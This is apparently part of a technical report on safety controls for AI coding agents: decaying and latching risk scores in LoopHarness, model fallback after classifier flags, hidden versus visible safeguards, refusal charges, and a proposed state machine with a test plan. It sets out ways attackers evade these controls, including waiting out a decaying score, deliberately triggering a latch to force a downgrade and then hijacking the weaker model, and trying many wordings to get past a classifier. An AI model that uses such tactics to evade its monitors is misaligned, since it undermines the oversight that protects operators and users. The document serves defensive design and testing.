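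LoopHarness keeps a risk score across tasks. When the score is high, it reduces the agent's permissions, blocks certain tasks or stops the agent altogether, but it doesn't switch models. After each task, it updates the score as follows:

new score = max(risk from this task, *γ* × old score).

If *γ* is below 1, the score decays geometrically, meaning that it shrinks by the same proportion each time. Evidence of size *ρ* has shrunk to *γᵏρ* after *k* tasks without further evidence. If a task is blocked while the score is at least *θ*, the block ends after

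*k* = ⌊ln(*ρ*/*θ*) / ln(1/*γ*)⌋ + 1

tasks, where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

Wu and colleagues used a *ρ* of 0.8, a threshold *θ* of 0.5 and a *γ* of 0.7. The score drops to 0.56 after one task and 0.392 after two, so an attacker has to wait for two tasks. The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so two tasks are enough however many the agent has left. Halving the threshold to 0.25, as a rule with hysteresis might, extends the wait only to four tasks. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 and raising *γ* to 0.99 extends it to 47, but the effects of a false alarm then last longer too.

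LoopHarness therefore latches some evidence by setting *γ* to 1 for the rest of the session, so that waiting no longer lowers the score. It does this only for violations that software can check against a rule, such as an altered memory record, a forged source, or rejected work resubmitted without a newer authorization. Other evidence of an attack still raises the score, but the increase fades. A legitimate action with serious consequences, such as an authorized deletion, doesn't raise the score, and neither does a verifying model's uncertainty. Latching on either would restrict every later task because of ordinary work or one model's uncertainty.

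By this standard, a classifier's flag on the login test wouldn't latch, because the flag is a judgment about text and the agent hasn't broken a rule that software can check. Claude Code latches on such flags anyway. Latching is easier to defend there than in LoopHarness because the session continues on another model with the same tools, but a false alarm still keeps the session on that model until someone resets it.

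The researchers compared the three ways of updating the score in 200 attack episodes for each waiting period. In each episode, suspicious evidence appeared, uneventful tasks followed, and the attacker then attempted an action that a high score should block.

| Uneventful tasks before the attempt | Attack success if the score resets | If it decays | If it latches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
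| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

The decaying score stopped working after two tasks, as the formula predicts. The agent completed at least 95.5% of the corresponding harmless tasks under all three rules, so the latch didn't interfere when there was no attack.

The main experiment ran 1,000 attack episodes against each system. Attackers succeeded in 0.1% of episodes against the full version of LoopHarness and in 88.4% to 97.6% against the baselines. LoopHarness still completed 96.9% of the harmless target tasks. Removing a single component raised the success rate of attacks aimed at that component to 96% or more.

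The difference is so large partly because Wu and colleagues designed the attacks so that each of the five types violated a condition that one LoopHarness component checks, and the baselines mostly lacked those checks. In a separate experiment, where the attacks left evidence within an individual task, a baseline that reset its safety state with each task let through only 6.2% of them in ten-task runs, and LoopHarness let through none. The experiments also used only one random seed and one assignment of models to roles, so they are stronger evidence that the latch closes a specific gap than of how it would perform in ordinary use.

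LoopHarness also limits damage without a latch, by using a budget and a separate check. The budget allows the agent *B* irreversible actions that break the operator's recorded rules or come with evidence of an attack. If at most *m* irreversible actions can happen per task, unauthorized actions that the software can recognize never exceed *B* + *m* − 1. Those it can't recognize average at most *m*/*δ*, where *δ* is the lowest chance that the check catches a task containing one and stops the run. With *B* = 3, *m* = 2 and *δ* = 0.5, the expected total is at most 3 + 2 − 1 + 4 = 8, however long the agent runs. Adding a latch reduces an attacker's opportunities.

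### Forcing a downgrade on someone else

An outsider can exploit a latch by triggering it deliberately. Wu and colleagues tested an attacker whose only goal was to do this. In those episodes, LoopHarness never completed the full set of tasks, whereas the agent always did with the ordinary safeguards alone. LoopHarness also recorded no forced stops, which would have referred the problem to the operator, so a job could remain unfinished all night without an alert.

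One trigger for the latch is a confirmed prompt injection, an instruction that someone has planted in text the agent reads. LoopHarness can correctly detect an attack and still give the attacker what they wanted. Wu and colleagues conclude that a latch needs an authenticated way to clear it that lifts only the restriction involved, but they didn't test one.

In a fallback system, the equivalent attack would leave the job running on a weaker model. An outsider could plant text that a classifier is likely to flag, and each planted passage would do more damage the longer the job stays on the weaker model. If the job returns to the original model after 200 calls, the attacker needs another flag after each return, though the same passage may trigger it if it is still in the context. With a latch, which prevents any return, one flag would keep the job on the weaker model until it ends.

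The weaker model may also be easier to hijack. OpenAI reports that Astra resists prompt injections significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If Fable and Opus 4.8 differ in the same way, an attacker could force a downgrade and then try to take control of the agent. Paddo reads Anthropic's attack tests as showing that every successful break ran on the fallback model, which fits this concern. But no experiment here measured such a two-step attack, and the weaker model's lower ability would limit what an attacker could do with it.

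False alarms can do the same damage without an attacker. LoopHarness had no false stops in 291 harmless episodes containing 3,395 tasks. Even if those tasks were independent, a false-stop rate as high as 0.088% per task would be consistent with this result at 95% confidence. At that rate, 59% of 1,000-task runs would stop because of a false alarm. Letting evidence fade limits the damage from each false alarm, but an attacker can then wait for the evidence to fade. A latch prevents this but makes each false alarm more damaging.

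### Hidden and visible safeguards

A provider can also make evasion harder by not revealing when a safeguard has acted. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, weakening the model's help with frontier model development without notifying users. After a public outcry, it made the safeguard visible and explained its original reasoning. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the explanation.

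According to Anthropic, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which let it release Fable quickly with very few false alarms.

One argument for hiding a safeguard is that it makes successful evasion harder to recognize. Suppose each new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting past the safeguard. Someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. If the system reports when the safeguard triggers, they know immediately which wordings worked. If it weakens answers without telling them, they have to judge the quality of all 20, and an answer that looks fine may still have been weakened. In the incentive condition, hiding the safeguard raises *c* and makes *q* difficult to estimate.

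Hiding a safeguard takes the same information away from honest users. If a hidden safeguard had weakened Fable during the login job, the developer might have found poor code in the morning without knowing whether the task was hard, the instructions were unclear or a safeguard had intervened. No hand-over marker would have shown which calls to review. Users also couldn't have corrected a misleading phrase, reported a false alarm or checked Anthropic's statement that false alarms were rare.

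A weakened answer does more harm in a long run because later calls build on earlier ones. If it came on call 10, it could affect the next 130 calls, and the agent would have no reason to recheck it. Visible fallback gives an attacker useful feedback, but it also lets a developer find where the fallback model took over.

Anthropic told WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". With the visible version, the API would also return a reason for each refusal. By Anthropic's reasoning, the visible version probably had to cover more harmless requests than the hidden one. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping this category of refusals entirely would have been much better.

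### Charging for refusals

Anthropic later tried a different deterrent, charging for refusals in the categories with the fewest false alarms, such as biology, even when the model produces no output. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

Someone who tries wordings until one works needs 1/*q* attempts on average, or 20 if *q* is 5%, at an average total cost of *c*/*q*. A small charge per attempt may matter little to a person testing one prompt, but it adds up for an automated system that tests millions. Refused requests also count against the account's rate limits in every category, so probing uses up capacity even when it is free.

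Anthropic doesn't charge for a cybersecurity refusal that arrives before any output, so developers avoid the cost of many false alarms in coding work. It does charge for any refusal that interrupts an answer, billing for the input and the output already written. The developer running the login job would therefore pay for both the interrupted call and the fallback model's attempt.

The charge also rises with the length of the request, so long-running agents pay more per refusal than people sending short probes to the classifier. Anthropic's sample refusal has 412 input tokens. A biology agent with as much context as the login job would send about 154,000. Before any discount for cached text, one false alarm in that agent's run would cost as much as about 370 probes the length of Anthropic's sample.

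## How should a switching rule be designed and tested?

After one false alarm, a latch can leave a job on the weaker model all night, while returning immediately can switch it back and forth between models. The rule below is meant to avoid both problems by requiring different evidence for each change of model. It is an untested proposal that follows from the hand-over experiments and the dwell-time arithmetic, not an established standard.

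### A proposed state machine

A state machine is a set of states together with the events that move a system from one state to another. In this one, the agent's software keeps track of the state:

```
from any state:
    confirmed violation or immediate-stop risk -> STOP

WORK (primary model)
    flag                  -> CHECK

CHECK (flagged output on hold)
    cleared               -> release the output, resume
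    not cleared           -> discard the output, FALLBACK

FALLBACK (weaker model)
    ready to return       -> TRIAL
    cannot do the task    -> STOP

TRIAL (primary model; no tool runs until the output passes)
    10 calls, no flag     -> WORK
    new trigger           -> CHECK
    same trigger again    -> FALLBACK, no more trials

STOP (no new actions; alert a person)
    person decides        -> WORK, FALLBACK or end the job
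    nobody answers        -> stay stopped
```

A step is one item in the job's plan, such as one page of the login system. It counts as completed once its tests pass and the software records the result. A trigger is the combination of a flag's category and the step the flag interrupted. The numbers here and in the table are starting points for testing.

| Transition | Evidence needed | State saved | Limit |
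|---|---|---|---|
| Work or trial to check | A classifier flag | Flagged text, category, current step | One check per flag; stop after 20 flags in a job |
| Check to work or trial | A second check clears the text, given the task and nearby files | The text and the verdict | The verdict covers only that text |
| Check to fallback | The second check upholds the flag or is uncertain | Files, visible history, progress record with idempotency keys | Two attempts at each step |
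| Fallback to trial | Two completed steps, ten minutes, flagged text out of the context, at least 40 calls of work left | Files and a short log of the fallback model's work | Two trials per job |
| Trial to work | Ten calls without a flag | Which model did each step | None |
| Trial to fallback | The same trigger again | Files, history, progress record | No more trials |
| Any state to stop | A listed risk, or a fallback model that refuses or fails twice | All of the above and the reason for stopping | Only a person can restart the job |

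The software decides when to hand over because models seem to judge this poorly. Li and colleagues told three strong models to pass each task to a weaker model once it was ready. Over 113 tasks, Kimi K3 never handed over, GLM-5.3 did so six times and GPT-5.6 Sol did so every time.

Dai and colleagues recommend a similar order of responses for automated operations. In their scheme, crossing a hard limit first restricts what the system may do. If trouble persists, the system switches to a conservative policy, and if high risk continues, it needs a person's approval. They also recommend logging the state, trigger, action and reason each time. An agent's software should keep this log in a file, because compaction can delete anything that exists only in the conversation.

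The limit of 20 flags comes from Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode pauses and Claude Code resumes asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. An allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the total, so an agent can't avoid the limit of 20 by alternating blocked actions with harmless ones.

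A developer can't build all of this alone, because only the provider can release output that its classifier has blocked. Anthropic's API offers no second check of the kind OpenAI runs, so a flag on that API would lead straight to the fallback state. In Claude Code, the developer could put the return conditions in a PreModelSwitch hook, a script that runs before a requested model change and can block it.

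### Waiting for a completed step

In the payments migration, the damage came from switching models in the middle of a step. Under the proposed rule, the system therefore holds the flagged output, lets running commands finish, and records their results before the fallback model starts. The fallback model then continues from the last completed step, with a record of anything done since.

Waiting could allow harm if the running command is itself harmful, so the wait should have a limit, perhaps 60 seconds, and shouldn't apply to anything on the immediate-stop list. Holding the output also keeps the user from watching the answer arrive. If the software streams the text, it can't take back what the user has already seen.

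### Uncertain scores and confirmed violations

The proposed rule switches to the fallback model when a flag is uncertain and stops the agent when software can verify a violation, such as a forged approval record. LoopHarness similarly latches only on evidence it can check.

This gives an attacker a reason to keep the evidence ambiguous, because an uncertain flag leads at most to a weaker model. A stricter rule would also stop the agent on uncertain flags, but then the developer could come back to an unfinished login system because of one odd test. Dai and colleagues suggest setting such thresholds by weighing missed detections against false alarms, delays and the reviewers' workload. A biology laboratory and a web developer could reasonably choose different thresholds.

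### When should the primary model get another try?

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives a return rule for a delivery robot that has to stay within a meter of its path. The robot's learned controller regains control only if its next action would keep the robot in a safe region and a minimum time has passed since the switch. The trial state uses the same two conditions. It holds each of the primary model's outputs until that output passes the classifier, and it requires a dwell time.

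The dwell time should require both a minimum number of minutes and a minimum number of completed steps, because an agent can spend ten minutes waiting for one set of tests or finish two trivial steps in a minute. Even then, a step can pass its tests and be wrong, as in the payments migration.

A return also has to last long enough to pay for itself. At the invented rates used earlier, a switch costs as much progress as 6.58 primary calls, and each call on the primary model instead of the fallback gains 0.51. A successful return therefore needs at least 13 calls to break even. A failed one costs two switches. If half of all trials fail immediately, a successful return has to last *n* calls, where

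0.5 × (0.513*n* − 6.58) > 0.5 × (2 × 6.58), or *n* > 38.5.

This is the reason for requiring 40 calls of remaining work. A developer who measured smaller hand-over losses could lower the figure.

The returning model should receive the edited files and a short log, because Ganz and colleagues found that a stronger model did worse when given a weaker model's full history. Li and colleagues found that the stronger model did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, and equally well in one, when they put the history in a log file instead of the context.

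It may sometimes be better to discard the weaker model's work. When Haiku 4.5 started a task and Opus 4.7 continued with its full history, the pair passed 69.2% of tasks at an average cost of $1.61. Restarting with Opus from scratch would have passed 79.2% for $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's abandoned work. In a real fallback, the stronger model does the early work, so the software would return to the checkpoint saved when the weaker model took over, not to the start of the task.

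The log should leave out the flagged text, since Anthropic warns that continuing without a reset leads to more refusals. But removing the text could hide evidence of a real attack, so the software should keep the text in a separate record that the second check can read but the primary model can't.

Each trial gives an attacker another attempt. Suppose harmful output has a 5% chance of getting past the classifier each time the primary model has the task. Over the first attempt and two trials, the chance that it gets past at least once is 14%, and each further trial would raise it. An attacker could also start a new job to reset the count, so the provider would need to count trials across all of an account's jobs.

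### Keeping a flag within one subagent

If a classifier flags a subagent that is writing security tests, only that subagent should change models. The software should report to the main agent which model did the work and save the flag in a record that covers the whole job.

That shared record matters because an attacker can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. A fallback system could handle this the way Claude Code's auto mode does. Auto mode checks the description of a subagent's task before the subagent starts, each action as it runs, and the full history of actions when the subagent finishes. If the last check finds a problem, auto mode adds a warning to the results that the main agent receives.

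The software should count flags from the same text as one. Otherwise, if 300 subagents read the same file and each gets a flag, the job would pass the limit of 20 flags almost immediately.

### When should the job stop?

Fallback is useful only if the weaker model is allowed and able to do the task. A virology project in Claude Code should therefore stop at the first refusal on Opus 5 and wait for someone with the right access.

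A model's inability to do a task is harder to detect than a refusal. Two failed attempts at the same step are better evidence of it than repeated actions, provided that the tests used to judge those attempts are reliable. Lei and Huang found that their cheaper model repeated an action three times in a row in 237 of 274 runs, and a rule that stopped for this would have ended all 237.

Some risks justify stopping before any second check or hand-over, because the harm may be permanent or because a weaker model could cause it too:

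- The agent is about to destroy data that has no backup, move money or send private information outside the company without authorization.
- The agent tries to leave its sandbox, disable monitoring or use credentials that the job didn't provide.
- The output appears to give specific help with a weapon that could kill large numbers of people.

A planted instruction on a web page is on the list only if the agent acts on it. If every planted instruction were on the list, anyone who could plant one could stop the job, as the attackers did to LoopHarness. If the agent doesn't act on it, the software can remove the page from the context and continue.

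Stopping also has to leave the system in a safe state. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a "fallback ladder" for robots that have no acceptable action left. The robot first brakes in a way engineers have already verified. If that isn't enough, it backs up to its last good position, then looks for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over. In the payments migration, the equivalent of braking would be undoing any unfinished database transaction.

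The last resort is a person, who may be asleep. In non-interactive runs, Claude Code's auto mode leaves a repeatedly blocked action undone and lets the agent keep working. That may suit the login job, where other pages don't depend on the blocked one, but it could be dangerous if later steps assume the action succeeded. If a job can't safely stay stopped until morning, someone should agree beforehand to be on call.

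People who are watching may not look closely either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that, in internal tests, the company's classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers who clicked through the prompts by hand. Both posts promote auto mode, but they support a rule under which the system rarely consults people and shows them the saved record when it does.

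### Twelve calls under the proposed rule

The following example covers 12 calls from the login job, with about 100 more still to come. A blocked attempt counts as a call.

| Call | Minute | Model | What happens | State afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fable | Updates the login form | Work |
| 2 | 1 | Fable | Writes the hostile-input test; the classifier flags it and the second check clears it | Work |
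| 3 | 2 | Fable | Runs the test, which passes | Work |
| 4 | 4 | Fable | Writes a password-guessing script to test the account lockout; the classifier flags it and the second check is uncertain | Fallback |
| 5 | 5 | Opus 4.8 | Writes a version that works only on the test server | Fallback |
| 6 | 8 | Opus 4.8 | Runs the script and completes the lockout step | Fallback |
| 7 | 15 | Opus 4.8 | Updates the password-reset page and completes that step | Trial |
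| 8 | 16 | Fable | Updates the session code | Trial |
| 9 | 17 | Fable | Goes back to the lockout step and opens the script | Trial |
| 10 | 18 | Fable | The classifier flags the script before Fable writes anything | Fallback, no more trials |
| 11 | 19 | Opus 4.8 | Adapts the script to the new session code | Fallback |
| 12 | 22 | Opus 4.8 | Runs the tests, which pass | Fallback |

The flag on call 2 is a false alarm, and with the second check it causes only a short delay. The flag on call 4 is less clearly a mistake, because the first version of the script would also work against other people's websites. This flag has the same trigger as the one on call 10, so the job stays with Opus.

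In this run, a latch would have done better. The failed trial added two switches, which cost as much as 13 primary calls, and Fable completed only two calls between them. If the lockout step hadn't come up again and Fable had kept the job for 100 calls, the return would have gained the equivalent of about 45 primary calls. A subagent could have avoided the problem by doing the lockout step on Opus while the main session stayed on Fable.

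### An experiment to compare return rules

Researchers could test these choices by inserting harmless flags into real agent tasks. They would first let the primary model finish each task uninterrupted and record its actions. They could then, as Li and colleagues did, replay those actions up to a chosen call in a fresh copy of the environment. Every return rule would start from the same files and history.

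The starting points need to match, because otherwise a tester could easily mistake an effect of timing for an effect of the rule. In Lei and Huang's results on 75 tasks, the stronger model solved 56 when it took over three actions before the recommended point, 52 at that point and 47 three actions after it. On another 50 tasks, it solved 38, 37 and 37 with the same three timings.

The test software would simulate a classifier flag at a random call. Half the flags should occur once, and half should recur whenever a particular phrase appears in the primary model's input. Using only one-off flags would overstate the benefit of returning to the primary model immediately, and using only recurring flags would overstate the benefit of a latch that keeps the agent on the fallback model. Some flags should also interrupt a tool call so that the researchers can measure the value of waiting for a completed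 step.

The main comparison would include five rules:

- Immediate return gives the task back after one fallback call.
- Fixed dwell gives it back after 20 fallback calls.
- Hysteresis gives it back when the classifier's score falls below a lower threshold.
- A latch never gives it back.
- The state machine follows the conditions above.

Anthropic doesn't publish its classifier scores, so researchers would need their own classifier for the hysteresis rule. They should also run each task without a flag to measure how much any interruption harms performance.

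| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Completion | Hidden tests, plus checks on the final data |
| Repeated actions | Tool logs and idempotency keys |
| Switches | Changes in the model that answered, in both directions |
| Time on each model | Calls, tokens, minutes and completed steps |
| Harmful output missed | A separate set of harmful tasks |
| Stops | Number, length and reason |

A run that ends before its flag provides no evidence about return rules. Ganz and colleagues handled a similar problem by comparing only tasks that had switched under every strategy. Even with that restriction, a test would need about 1,500 unmatched runs per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference when the completion rate is near 65%. Matching should reduce that number.

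To measure how much harmful output each rule misses, the researchers would give every rule the same attacks and count, for each model, the harmful passages that reach a user, file or tool. They can't get this from harmless flags. They could avoid generating real attack code by having their classifier treat a harmless code word as prohibited. The code word test would measure leaks during waits and trial returns, but not how well a commercial classifier recognizes attacks.

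### Getting the data from Inspect and Anthropic

Inspect can already collect much of this when its `fallback_models` option is on. The `fallbacks` column in its results counts requests, not switches. UK AISI includes requests from subagents and scorers, as well as calls that sticky routing sent straight to the fallback model. One flag followed by 50 sticky-routed calls therefore counts as 51, even though the agent switched once.

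Anthropic provides the missing detail in `usage.iterations`, a list of the attempts made for each call. Inspect saves this list in its log when a fallback model answers. With Opus 4.8 as the only fallback model, the entries mean the following:

| Entries for one call | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fable only, as an ordinary message | Fable handled the call |
| Fable as an ordinary message, then Opus 4.8 as a fallback message | A classifier flagged Fable's attempt, and Opus 4.8 took over |
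| Opus 4.8 only, as a fallback message | Sticky routing skipped Fable |

The researchers also have to check the stop reason, because Opus 4.8 may have refused too. Each entry includes token counts, so they can add up the tokens each model used.

Sticky routing would spoil the main comparison because it could keep a conversation on Opus when the tested rule requires an immediate return. For the five rules, the researchers should leave `fallback_models` off, which also turns off sticky routing, and write an agent that chooses the model for each call. Any real classifier flags would then appear as refusals, which the researchers could analyze separately. They could run Anthropic's fallback as a sixth condition.

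### Reporting fallback beside safety

A rule that sent every call to the weaker model would miss no harmful output from the primary model, but it would make the primary model useless. Robotics researchers face the same problem with robots that avoid collisions by hardly moving. Zhong and colleagues treat missed collisions as their main safety measure for predictions, but they argue that researchers should report both how often a robot collides and how often it uses its fallback.

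Several controllers were each tested in 600 simulated episodes. A "shield" is a fixed check that rejects actions predicted to break physical safety limits.

| Controller | Success | Collisions | Stuck | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Learned ranking of actions, no shield | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Random choice of actions, with shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |
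| Learned ranking with shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

A controller that chose actions at random behind a shield had fewer collisions than one that used the learned ranking without a shield, but it succeeded about half as often and got stuck more than twice as often.

A report on agent fallback should likewise give the share of calls on the fallback model, the number of stopped jobs, and the amount of harmful output missed. If the latch completes as many jobs as the state machine and misses no more harmful output, developers should use the latch, because it is much simpler to build and leaves attackers fewer transitions to exploit.
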